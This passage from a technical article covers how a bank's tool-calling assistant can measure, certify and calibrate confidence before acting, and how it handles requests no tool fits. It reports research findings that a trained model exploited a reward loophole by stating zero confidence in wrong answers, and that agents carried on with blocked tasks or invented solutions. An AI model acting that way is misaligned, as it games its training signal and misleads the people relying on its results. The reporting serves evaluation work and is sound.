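where AUROC is the chance that a right choice has a higher score than a wrong one. The measure ranges from 0 to ½ and always improves if either accuracy or ranking improves while the other stays the same.

The choice of measure can change which method ranks best. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the system with lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking scored better on AURC because the other system made a few confident errors. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. The same could easily happen in tests of unmatched requests, where "none" is the hardest label to get right. If a tester labels a request "none" but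 overlooks an action that fulfils it, a good system may choose that action with high confidence, and AURC would penalise it heavily.

AURC is still used, for example in *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026). Zhou, Gruber and colleagues adapt it for training in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2026), but they also object that the relative order of very confident examples often means little. Giving confident errors some extra weight is defensible, because a higher threshold won't remove them. But a bank that plans to act on 80% to 90% of requests has little use for an average over all coverages. It should compare the systems' risk within that range. Traub and colleagues likewise suggest restricting AUGRC to the relevant part of the curve.

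### Certifying a limit on risk

A low error rate in a test may be due to luck. To claim with some confidence that the risk is below a limit, a team can fix the threshold, draw a new random sample of requests, label them, and count the errors among those the assistant acts on.

Suppose the limit is 1% and the assistant makes no error in n actions. If the true risk were above 1%, the chance of this result would be below 0.99ⁿ. For n = 299, this is just under 5%. An error-free sample of 299 actions therefore supports the claim "at most 1%" with 95% confidence. With the strict threshold, which has a coverage of 60%, the bank would have to label about 500 requests to get 299 actions. If it finds errors, it needs a larger sample:

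| Errors found | Actions needed to support "at most 1%" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The bank has to choose the sample size in advance. If it keeps labelling until the count looks good, the 95% no longer holds.

Geifman and El-Yaniv use the general version of this calculation. For e errors in m actions, the upper limit on the risk is the value b that solves

Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(m, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ

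where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j actions out of m and δ is the accepted chance of a false claim, here 5%. The left side is the probability of at most e errors if the true risk is b.

In the worked example, the strict threshold had 3 errors in 600 actions. The measured risk is 0.5%, but the upper limit on the true risk is about 1.3%, so the bank cannot claim "at most 1%". The middle threshold had 30 errors in 860 actions, and its upper limit of about 4.7% supports a claim of "at most 5%". Both limits assume that the bank chose the thresholds before it saw these requests.

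Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on CIFAR-10 with a confidence of 99.9%. They used about 5,000 images to choose each threshold and another 5,000 to check it. Without a threshold, the classifier was wrong on about 6.5% of the images.

| Risk limit | Risk on the check images | Coverage on the check images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 3% | 2.61% | 89.7% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

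The risk stayed within the limit each time, and the classifier could still label most of the images. How many it can label depends on how well the scores rank the errors. The guarantee holds for any score, but with a poor one the assistant may have to decline nearly every request to meet the limit.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) uses a related method to choose thresholds for language models that replace doubtful details with vaguer statements. It repeats each experiment 100 times with new calibration data, and the measured risk is consistently close to the target.

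Overall risk can be within its limit while the risk for one action is dangerously high. If 540 of the 600 requests above the strict threshold were balance checks without an error and the other 60 were transfers, all three errors would be in transfers. The risk for transfers would then be 5%, ten times the overall figure. The bank should therefore certify transfers separately, which requires enough labelled transfers.

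### Correcting for several thresholds

Teams usually try many thresholds and keep the best. This makes a false claim of safety more likely, because each unsafe threshold they test could pass by luck. With ten independent tests at 5% each, the chance that at least one unsafe threshold passes can reach 40%. Tests on the same sample are not independent, but the team still needs to correct for testing several thresholds.

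In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) test separately whether the risk at each threshold is too high, and certify only the thresholds for which the sample rules this out. The simplest correction for testing several thresholds, Bonferroni's, divides the accepted chance of a false claim by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds, each must pass at 0.5% instead of 5%. To support a risk limit of 1%, an error-free sample must then contain 528 actions instead of 299, and with 1,000 thresholds it must contain 986.

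Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the number of tests with a binary search, which halves the range of possible thresholds at each step. With 5,000 examples, this takes 13 steps, so they divide the 5% by 13. An error-free sample would then need 554 actions.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids the division. The team sets the order in advance, usually from the strictest threshold to the most lenient, then tests each threshold at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that this method certified much better thresholds than the Bonferroni correction in their experiments.

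The method works poorly when the strictest threshold lets very few requests through. If the assistant acts on only 50 requests, even zero errors can't support a limit of 1%, so the procedure stops immediately. The team should use separate data to choose a starting threshold that will produce enough actions. It can also start from several thresholds, but it must then divide the 5% among them.

Choosing the most lenient threshold whose measured risk is within the limit can be unsafe, because risk doesn't always fall as the threshold rises. In the ten-request example, the risk of system B rises to 50% after six requests and falls to 30% after ten. A lenient threshold can therefore appear safe because of a chance dip in the measured risk. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, examined a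 published method that chooses thresholds in nearly this way and constructed a case in which the true risk exceeds the limit.

Their alternative starts from a threshold already known to be safe and searches only a short way beyond it. The length of the search depends on the safety margin, which is the true coverage multiplied by the gap between the risk limit and the true risk. If the strict threshold has a true coverage of 60% and a true risk of 0.5%, and the limit is 5%, the margin is 0.6 × 4.5%, or 2.7%. With 1,000 calibration requests, the method could move past at most 28 further requests in the ranking. This is very cautious, since the middle threshold adds 260 requests and still has a measured risk of only 3.5%.

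The guarantee is also weaker than the one in *Learn then Test*. It limits the average risk across calibration samples, so the risk at a threshold set from one sample may still exceed the limit. For a bank that calibrates once and uses the same threshold for months, fixed-sequence testing seems the better choice.

### When the traffic changes

All these guarantees assume that future requests come from the same source as the labelled sample, and most also assume that the requests are independent. Neither assumption is certain to hold in practice. If a payment system fails, hundreds of customers may ask about the same problem on the same day, and a sample from that day contains much less information than the same number of independent requests would.

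A change in the share of unmatched requests is enough to break a certified limit. Suppose that 20 of the middle threshold's 30 errors were false acceptances and 10 were wrong actions on supported requests. The assistant therefore acted on 20% of the unmatched requests. If their share rises from 10% to 30%, perhaps because a competitor has started to advertise payment recalls, the expected numbers for 1,000 requests change as follows:

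| | 10% unmatched | 30% unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong actions on supported requests | 10 | 8 |
| Requests acted on | 860 | 713 |
| Selective risk | 3.5% | 9.5% |

The assistant and its threshold have not changed, but the risk is now almost twice the certified limit of 5%. Coverage has also fallen, so the bank might assume that the assistant has become more careful.

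The calibration sample must also come from real traffic. A test set with many near misses is useful for comparing systems, but a limit certified on it applies only to traffic with the same mix. The limit may also no longer hold after any change to the assistant. A new model version or a rewritten tool description can shift all the scores, and adding an action changes which requests are unmatched. The bank should certify the threshold again after each change.

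Between certifications, it can monitor the share of unmatched requests by labelling a small random sample every week, including requests the assistant acted on. In the example above, the expected risk passes 5% when the share reaches about 16%. The risk can also rise while the share stays the same. If customers who used to ask for hotel bookings now ask for payment recalls, the unmatched requests become harder to recognise, and the assistant will act on more than 20% of them. The weekly check must therefore also measure how often the assistant acts on unmatched requests.

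## How far confidence scores can be trusted

The cost rule works only if the assistant's confidence scores are close to its real chance of being right. If a bank acts on requests with a score above 90%, but the assistant is right on only 70% of them, the bank will make far more errors than it planned for. Calibration is how closely the scores match how often the assistant is right.

### Measuring calibration

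The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts requests into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right actions. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of requests in each bin:

ECE = Σ (requests in the bin ÷ all requests) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose the bank tests its assistant on 1,000 requests:

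| Confidence | Requests | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 2 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 3 points |
| 90–100% | 500 | 96% | 90% | 6 points | 3 points |

The ECE is 8 percentage points, usually written as 0.08. It depends partly on where the tester sets the bin boundaries, so some researchers use a smoothed version without bins.

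A score can have a low ECE without being useful. The assistant in the table is right on 760 of the 1,000 requests. If it reported a confidence of 76% every time, all requests would fall into one bin with no gap between confidence and accuracy, and the ECE would be zero. But the bank could not use this score to choose which requests to decline, because any threshold would accept all of them or none. Subramani and colleagues give the same warning about a system that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70%.

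Scores can also be badly calibrated and still put requests in a useful order. If the assistant halved all its scores, they would be badly calibrated, but the order of the requests would stay the same. The bank could halve its threshold and act on the same requests as before. AUROC measures only this order, not calibration. Giving every request the same score results in an AUROC of 50%, the same as guessing.

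### Where the scores come from

A team that uses a language model can get a confidence score in four main ways:

| Source | Method | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Multiply the probabilities the model gave to each piece of its tool call | Access to the probabilities |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | One more instruction or question |
| Agreement | Run the same request several times and compare the results | Several times the computing |
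| Internal states | Train a classifier on the model's internal vectors to predict whether the call is right | An open model and labelled calls |

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) compared several confidence scores on BFCL, the Berkeley test of tool calls, using eight open models with up to 12 billion parameters. On requests that the available tools could serve, the product of the token probabilities had an average AUROC of 76%. Agreement across ten samples reached 72% when only identical text counted, and 74% when different ways of writing the same call also counted. The model's judgement of its own call reached 68%.

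Repeated sampling adds little here because tool calls leave a model few choices. The average token probability was 0.97 in tool calls, compared with 0.71 in answers to factual questions. In one example, a model added an unnecessary year to a request for a sculpture's value, and all ten samples contained the same mistake. The token probabilities still indicated some uncertainty where the year began.

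These results also show that the best-calibrated score is not always the best at ranking. The score based only on the least certain token had a calibration error of 0.075, about half the full product's 0.147, but its AUROC was four points lower.

Many commercial models don't reveal token probabilities, so their users have to rely on agreement or stated confidence. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, compared the two on questions that require facts from several documents, which the models could search for and read. Agreement across five runs per question detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 73% for GPT-5 and 74% for Llama 3.1 70B. Stated confidence reached only 52%, 55% and 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

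Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised the accuracy of these three models from 74–82% to 87–88%, but the runs agreed on only 54–62% of questions. Gemini 3 Pro gained only about one percentage point. Checking for agreement cannot catch an error that a model makes every time, and such errors are common in some models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61% of the errors were on questions where its ten runs followed at most two different paths. A bank that uses this method must also compare the proposed calls before executing any of them, or it may send the same payment three times.

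*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that in longer tasks, with up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging confidence over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task.

Classifiers trained on a model's internal states do not need repeated runs. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) compares one such classifier with two methods based on repeated sampling. The classifier caught more of the wrong calls but raised more false alarms and had lower overall accuracy.

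### MICE

MICE, the trained classifier that Subramani and colleagues used to test the cost rule, combines token probabilities with internal states. They expected a call that takes shape gradually over a model's layers to be more reliable than one that changes drastically in the last few. MICE tests this in four steps:

1. The language model writes a tool call.
2. MICE turns the internal state at each earlier layer into text, as if that layer were the last. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so this produces 31 drafts. Those from the first two thirds of the layers look like random characters, and later ones increasingly resemble the final call.
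3. A second language model measures how similar each draft is to the final call.
4. A classifier combines these similarities with the raw confidence, which is the product of the token probabilities without formatting. It then estimates the probability that the call is right.

The best version used a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. Subramani and colleagues trained it on 1,500 calls, 30 for each of the 50 tools (APIs) in their test. A call counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

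They also tried a much simpler way to correct the raw confidence scores, which sorts the training calls into 25 bins and replaces each new score with the share of correct calls in its bin. The last three columns of the table give the average value per request, where never acting scores 0 and the penalty for a wrong call is 1/9 (low risk), 1 (medium risk) or 9 (high risk).

| Model | Score | Calibration error | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
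|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Raw | 0.184 | 0.351 | 0.015 | −0.323 |
| | Recalibrated | 0.041 | 0.356 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| | MICE | 0.040 | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Raw | 0.229 | 0.240 | −0.129 | −0.579 |
| | Recalibrated | 0.050 | 0.229 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| | MICE | 0.032 | 0.248 | 0.072 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Raw | 0.312 | 0.231 | −0.209 | −1.528 |
| | Recalibrated | 0.036 | 0.229 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
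| | MICE | 0.041 | 0.237 | 0.071 | 0.013 |

MICE cut the calibration error of Llama 3 8B from 0.184 to 0.040, and simple recalibration did about as well, cutting it to 0.041. But MICE is better at separating right calls from wrong ones. At high risk, using the recalibrated score was no better than never acting, while MICE identified a few calls that were safe enough to make. Its lead over the recalibrated score at high risk was statistically significant for the two larger models but not for Llama 3.2 3B.

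These gains are small. The low-risk figures imply that Llama 3 8B made the right call only about 42% of the time. A perfect confidence score would therefore have yielded about 0.42 at every level of risk, and MICE achieved about 6% of that at high risk. This maximum would be higher for a model that made the right call more often.

MICE also needs labelled calls for the tools it judges. With 150 training examples or fewer, a smoother version of recalibration that does not use bins worked best. MICE did better with 300 examples than this version did with all 1,500. When Subramani and colleagues left one API out of the training data and tested MICE on it, the advantage over recalibration disappeared. A bank that adds an action should therefore label some calls to it before relying on MICE scores for that action.

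In the two studies, raw confidence was too high for the Llama models, which were often wrong, and too low for the models that Ye and colleagues tested, which were right on most requests. A team has to check token probabilities on its own requests, because they could be too high or too low.

### How tools affect stated confidence

Using a tool can also change how confident a model is. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without tools, with a tool, and after training it to use the tool. The table shows its average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three cases, so a lower figure is better.

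| Questions | Tool | Without the tool | With the tool | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Python | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Python | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Python | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

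Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while Python made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question, whereas a faulty program often stops with an error message. They used search only for factual questions and Python only for mathematics, so the subject matter may explain part of the difference. Even with Python, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was still at least 86%.

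Most of a bank's tools probably fall between these two. A search of the help pages for "take back a transfer" will return pages about transfers, which might make an assistant more confident that it can fulfil the request. A payment tool that rejects an invalid account number gives clearer feedback. But `transfer_money` would run without an error even if the assistant called it when a customer asked to take back a payment, so the lack of an error isn't evidence that the customer got what they wanted.

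### Training a model to state its confidence

Researchers have also tried to train models to state their confidence more accurately. A common reward starts with 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. At a stated confidence of 90%, a right answer gets 0.99 and a wrong one gets −0.81. For a given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance that the answer is right.

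Xuan and colleagues found a loophole in this reward. Any answer given with zero confidence earns 0, whether it is right or wrong, so a model can avoid penalties by giving wrong answers and stating no confidence in them. With this reward, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) on Natural Questions was 0.091, compared with 0.528 after ordinary search training, but its accuracy was 22.3% instead of 43.1%.

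An alternative training reward gives at least 1 for any right answer and at most 0 for any wrong one, and varies with confidence within those limits. It raised accuracy slightly, to 45.5%, and AUROC from 60.0% to 69.9%. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.303, still high but much lower than after ordinary training.

Another problem is that a model learns only from the confidence values it tries. Wang and colleagues found that three models rarely stated a confidence below 50%. They also prove that the reward's effect on each value is proportional to how often the model already uses it, so a model that almost never states 30% has little chance to learn when 30% would be right. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the common reward and tested it on two sets of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

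Their remedy is an extra round of training before the rewards begin:

1. The model answers each question 50 times.
2. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% of the answers were right, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one.
3. The training data contain equal numbers of answers for each target value, so the model practises the whole range.
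4. The model learns confidence from all the answers, but reasoning only from the right ones.

Models that went through this round before training with the common reward had an ECE of 8.6% on mathematics, compared with 14.5% for models trained on the reward alone. On general questions, ECE was 18.2% instead of 31.2%. AUROC was four points higher on mathematics and two points higher on general questions.

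Without the later reward training, the extra round improved calibration on general questions (ECE fell from 46.9% to 25.5%) but made the ranking worse (AUROC fell from 65.7% to 61.2%). A bank that compared only calibration errors would have preferred a score that is worse at identifying requests to decline.

### Whether calibration is needed at all

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, argue that calibration isn't enough for deciding when to abstain, and isn't required either. A model that gives every answer a score of 76% is calibrated if 76% of its answers are right, but its scores can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Badly calibrated scores, however, can still rank every right answer above every wrong one. Luo, Wu and colleagues therefore train directly for a better risk–coverage curve.

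During training, the method collects 1,536 answers and ranks them by the model's stated confidence. It rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, using weights derived from AURC that increase with rank, so the most confident errors receive the largest penalties. The table compares three ways of training Qwen2.5-7B, each tested on a version of HotpotQA that sometimes lacks the necessary evidence.

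| Reward | ECE | AURC (lower is better) | Accuracy on the most confident 10% | Accuracy on the most confident 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| Right answers and calibration | 0.05 | 0.51 | 53.5% | 50.4% |
| Ranking | 0.24 | 0.44 | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The model trained for calibration had by far the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), but the one trained for ranking was much better at choosing which answers to give. On questions where all three models were right or all three were wrong, the ranking model's average confidence was 89% for right answers and 52% for wrong ones. The calibrated model's averages were 45% and 39%, which makes it hard to set a useful threshold.

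However, the cost rule requires the probability that an action is right, which a ranking does not provide. In their own test on medical exam questions, Luo and colleagues aimed for an accuracy of at least 75% and used separate questions to choose the confidence threshold. For the ranking model, the threshold was a stated confidence of 100%, and the answers that reached it were right 78.9% of the time. A bank whose errors cost nine times as much as a right action earns needs 90% accuracy to break even. If it took a stated 100% literally when the model was right only 78.9% of the time, it would act and lose money.

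The same test is weaker evidence for the ranking method than it seems, because both models answered so few questions. Judging by the coverage figures, the calibrated model answered only about 18 of the 1,273 questions and the ranking model about 38. The calibrated model missed the target with an accuracy of 72.2%, but one more correct answer would have put it above 75%.

A team can get both good ranking and good calibration by choosing a score for its ranking and calibrating it afterwards. Ye and colleagues point out that a correction that always maps higher scores to higher scores leaves the ranking unchanged. If 79% of the answers with a stated confidence of 100% are right, the team can replace 100% with 79%. This changes where the threshold should be, but not which score ranks answers better. But when models judged their own calls, the share of right calls rose, fell and rose again as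 confidence increased, so no such correction could calibrate that score.

A team that needs only one threshold can skip calibration and measure the risk at several candidate thresholds on labelled requests, as methods for certifying a threshold do. Calibrated scores are more useful when the cost of an error varies. A bank, for example, can use them to calculate different thresholds for a £10 transfer and a £9,000 transfer without collecting a separate labelled sample for each amount.

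In the MICE results, recalibration alone raised the high-risk value for Llama 3.2 3B from −1.528 to 0, the same value as never acting. This prevented serious losses, but to do better than never acting, the assistant also needed a score that ranked the calls better.

### Whether the scores work on unmatched requests

The MICE data contain no unmatched requests, and neither do the data in some other studies. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) tests classifiers of internal states on 18 models, but all 750 of its requests have a suitable function.

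A score that is perfectly calibrated on supported requests can still fail in real traffic. Suppose the bank receives 900 supported requests and 100 unmatched ones, and acts when confidence is above 90%. The assistant acts on 600 of the supported requests and gets 570 right. The result then depends on how many unmatched requests also score above 90%:

| Unmatched requests above the threshold | Right actions | Errors | Share right | Net value if an error costs 9 |
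|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 570 | 30 | 95.0% | 300 |
| 10 | 570 | 40 | 93.4% | 210 |
| 60 | 570 | 90 | 86.4% | −240 |

A calibration test on supported requests would give the same result in all three cases. The test, like a score normalised across candidates, is based on the assumption that one of the actions is right.

Ye and colleagues tested this more directly by adding BFCL's irrelevance questions, for which the only available tool is useless. They kept the questions for which a model made a call anyway, between 37 and 215 of the 240 depending on the model, and counted all these calls as errors. The scores still worked:

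| Score | AUROC, supported requests only | AUROC, with irrelevance questions |
|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 76% | 78% |
| Agreement across ten samples (identical text) | 72% | 74% |
| Model's judgement of its own call | 68% | 71% |

Declining the least certain 30% of calls raised accuracy by about ten points when the irrelevance questions were included. A confidence score can therefore catch some of a model's false acceptances.

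But many of these questions are unrelated to the available tools. One asks for the area of a triangle when the only tool calculates body mass index. A near miss such as "Take back the £200 I sent Amira from my current account" may be much harder to catch. The model can copy the payee, amount and account from the request, so it will probably give these tokens high probabilities. Any doubt about whether to act would show mainly at the start of the call, where the model chooses between a call and a refusal and then picks a tool. A bank with access to token probabilities could test a separate score based on the first few tokens. Repeated sampling would not help if the model chose `transfer_money` every time.

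Asking a model whether a task is possible may work better than asking whether its answer is right. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for the probability that a task was feasible. Half the retail tasks were ordinary, and the rest had a missing prerequisite, unclear or conflicting requirements, or an obstacle that appeared only during the work. The command-line tasks were a similar mix, including one that required recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed.

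The stated probability separated feasible from blocked tasks with an AUROC of 89% for command-line work but only 63% for customer service in an online shop, which is closer to the bank's situation. The calibration errors were 0.19 and 0.31 respectively. Chen and colleagues then searched automatically for better instructions and control software around the model, without changing the model itself. Two searches raised the AUROC for the shop to 83% and 86%, but the version with the higher AUROC completed only 28% of the feasible tasks, compared with 59% for the other.

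The model also sometimes continued with a task after recognising that it was blocked. In a separate run on 64 blocked command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 but handled only 26 correctly, where correct handling meant formally giving up for the right reason without making up a result. A bank that relies on a feasibility score should therefore have software outside the model apply the threshold and block the call.

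A model's internal states may also contain a useful signal. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use them to predict whether a task needed a tool, with an AUROC of 89% to 96% across six models. This prediction doesn't show whether an available tool fits. A customer who wants a transfer back needs a tool, but the bank has none that can do it. The closest evidence on fit comes from the SCOPE probe, which did well on unsupported banking intents but had apparently seen examples of them in training.

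A team should include unmatched requests in the data it uses to train and calibrate a score, and label every call on them as wrong. It should also check near misses separately, because a score can be well calibrated overall and still be far too high for them. If 1% of the requests above the threshold are near misses and the assistant gets all of them wrong, they raise the overall error rate by only about one percentage point, even though every customer who asked for a payment back would have paid twice.

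## What to do with a request once it is found unmatched

An assistant that recognises an unmatched request can still handle it badly, for example by asking for details it cannot use. It has five main responses, which it can consider in this order:

| Response | When to use it | Example request | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | Some answer would make a supported action fit | "Can you sort out this morning's transfer?" | Asks whether the customer wants to send more or get the money back |
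| Do the part that can be done | The customer would want that part even without the rest | "Freeze my card and cancel my gym membership" | Freezes the card and explains that the membership continues |
| Offer the nearest action | It serves part of the customer's purpose | "Stop all payments from my account" | Explains that freezing the card would not stop standing orders, then asks whether to freeze it |
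| Pass the request to a person | Someone at the bank can do what the assistant cannot | "Take back the transfer I made this morning" | Explains that it can't take back transfers and hands over the details |
| Say that the action is unavailable | None of the other responses applies | "Book me a hotel in Leeds" | Says that it can't book hotels |

The nearest action is the one closest to the customer's purpose, whatever its wording. The assistant should not offer "transfer money" to a customer who wants to undo a transfer. Doing only part of a request can leave the customer worse off. If someone wants to move £5,000 out of savings to buy euros, and the bank does not sell euros, the assistant should check with the customer before moving the money.

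### When a question is worth asking

Huang, Zhang and colleagues define the value of a question in *CLEAT* (2026) as the expected result if the assistant asks it, minus the expected result if the assistant carries on without it. In their example, an assistant must choose between two flights with the same airline that differ only in arrival time. Asking about a deadline could settle the choice, while asking which airline the customer prefers would reveal something about the customer but wouldn't help the assistant choose.

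The same calculation works for the bank. Suppose a customer writes "Can you sort out this morning's transfer?", and there is a 60% chance that they want to send more and a 40% chance that they want the money back. A right action scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, declining scores 0, and asking a question loses 0.1 because it takes up the customer's time.

- Sending more money without asking is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.
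- Declining is worth 0.
- Asking, then sending money only if the customer wants that, is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.5.

If the customer has clearly asked for the money back, no answer to a further question would make a supported action fit, so asking one has a value of −0.1. The exception is a question about a detail that a colleague will need after a handover, such as which transfer the customer means.

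Huang, Zhang and colleagues estimated these values by running a model repeatedly from the same point in a conversation, with and without a given question. They trained a small controller to predict the difference and to ask only when the predicted difference was positive. With a four-billion-parameter model, the method scored 13.2 percentage points above the best alternative on a travel-planning test. The value of a question also changed as the model learned, because an answer helps only if the model can use it.

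### How often models choose the wrong response

On the When2Call benchmark, some models often asked for more details when no tool fitted the request. In more recent tests, where models carry out real actions, they also often ask the wrong question or none at all.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on simulated everyday apps for tasks such as shopping and email. The best agents succeeded on 61.8% of tasks with an impossible goal, 50.0% of ambiguous tasks and 67.7% of tasks that needed the user's approval, with 102 tasks of each kind. In one impossible task, the user wants to forward an email to an address that does not exist. The agent has to report the problem, get the right address and send the email. The simulated user always had an alternative like this, so the 61.8% does not measure how well agents stop when there is nothing else to do.

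Some agents noticed a problem and then invented a solution. A bank's assistant would make this mistake if it found a payee's account closed and picked another saved account in the same name. Other agents asked questions too vague for the user to tell what was wrong. In the tasks they failed, agents asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions. When GPT-5.5 received all the user's answers in advance, its success rate on the whole test rose from 41.8% to 78.1%.

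*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) examines what happens when different kinds of information are missing. The study took 48 tasks that agents carry out with software tools and removed the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or a rule about what the agent may do. It tested five models, each with four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. The table shows averages over all 20 combinations.

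| Missing from the task | Completed | Followed the rules | Both | Both, if the agents' questions had been answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| A rule | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The agents received no replies to their questions. For the last column, the researchers took each run in which an agent asked something and replaced its result with the average for the complete version of the task. This assumes that a reply would have supplied everything that was missing.

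An agent can hardly follow a rule it hasn't been given, so the 0.0% partly reflects the test's design. But the small gain in the last column suggests that agents asked a question in only about 4% to 5% of the runs with a missing rule. Unlike a missing goal, which often stops an agent, a missing rule gives it no reason to stop. A bank should therefore have its software require confirmation before every transfer rather than rely on the model to ask whether a payment needs approval.

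How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. In runs with unclear or missing information, agents asked questions 26.6% of the time with one harness and 8.5% to 10.7% of the time with the other three. All the tasks were possible, so these results apply to unclear requests, not unmatched ones.

Even when agents ask, they often ask about something the user has already told them. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) examines 609 questions from agents that operate a computer for a user. Of these, 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, only 24% were about one the user had left out, and 23% were not about a requirement. Some of the 53% were probably requests for confirmation, which are reasonable before an important action.

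### Less specific answers and less specific actions

An assistant that is unsure of a detail can sometimes give a vaguer answer instead of none. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (February 2026) tests this on biographies and other long factual answers. The method splits an answer into single claims and prompts the model for its confidence in each. For a doubtful claim, the model writes several vaguer versions, and the method keeps the most specific one that passes a confidence threshold. For example, if the model is unsure of Amelia Earhart's exact birth date, the answer might give only the month or the year.

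The researchers compared this with deleting doubtful claims, using five models. They measured coverage as the share of information that remained in the answer. The area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better, was on average 20.7% lower for biographies and 13.2% lower for the other answers. The largest improvement was 35.6%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies.

These experiments cover only text, and the results may not extend to actions. If Earhart was born on 24 July 1897, she was also born in 1897, so the vaguer claim is true whenever the specific one is. But a broader action isn't always right when the specific one is. If the assistant does not know which of two cards a customer has lost, freezing both may leave the customer unable to pay for dinner. The bank can give vaguer information, such as "within two working days" instead of "at 3 pm tomorrow", but it should describe a substitute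 action and ask for consent before taking it.

### Passing a request to a person

A handover works best before the customer becomes frustrated. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines an August 2024 experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. An AI agent handled 11,069 customer service chats while human workers supervised and could take over. The researchers compared these with similar chats that workers handled from the start.

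| Reason for the handover | Chats | Length of chat | Customer rating (out of 5) | Customers who came back about the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a request beyond the agent's abilities | 4,879 | +19.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Software detected frustration | 954 | +40.8% | −0.93 | +6 points |
| The worker decided to step in | 1,362 | +9.5% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |

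Workers put less effort into chats handed to them because the customer was frustrated, replying more slowly and writing fewer messages. The chats were not randomly assigned to groups, so frustrated customers may also have had harder problems. Still, the results support handing over a request as soon as the assistant recognises it is unmatched. The assistant should pass on what the customer wants and what it has already done, so that the customer does not have to start again.

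The assistant also has to recognise which requests need a person. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports precision and recall above 90% for handovers by a language model that questions distressed customers and directs them to the right team.

### Grouping requests that need the same thing

A record of unmatched requests can also show what the system lacks. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes that agents log each refusal under a category, such as insufficient evidence or a policy conflict. A high refusal rate may point to missing tools, unclear policies or an assistant that is too cautious.

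The next step is to find requests that need the same missing action. Researchers on entity linking faced a similar problem with NIL mentions, since several of them may refer to the same missing entity. The name alone does not settle this. Heist and Paulheim show four Wikipedia lists that mention a "James Lake", and these are two different lakes, a musician and a soap opera character. Their 2023 system, NASTyLinker, works in three steps:

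1. It scores how similar each mention is to other mentions and to entries in the knowledge base, from 0 to 1.
2. It groups mentions that are very similar to each other and attaches any entry that closely matches one of them.
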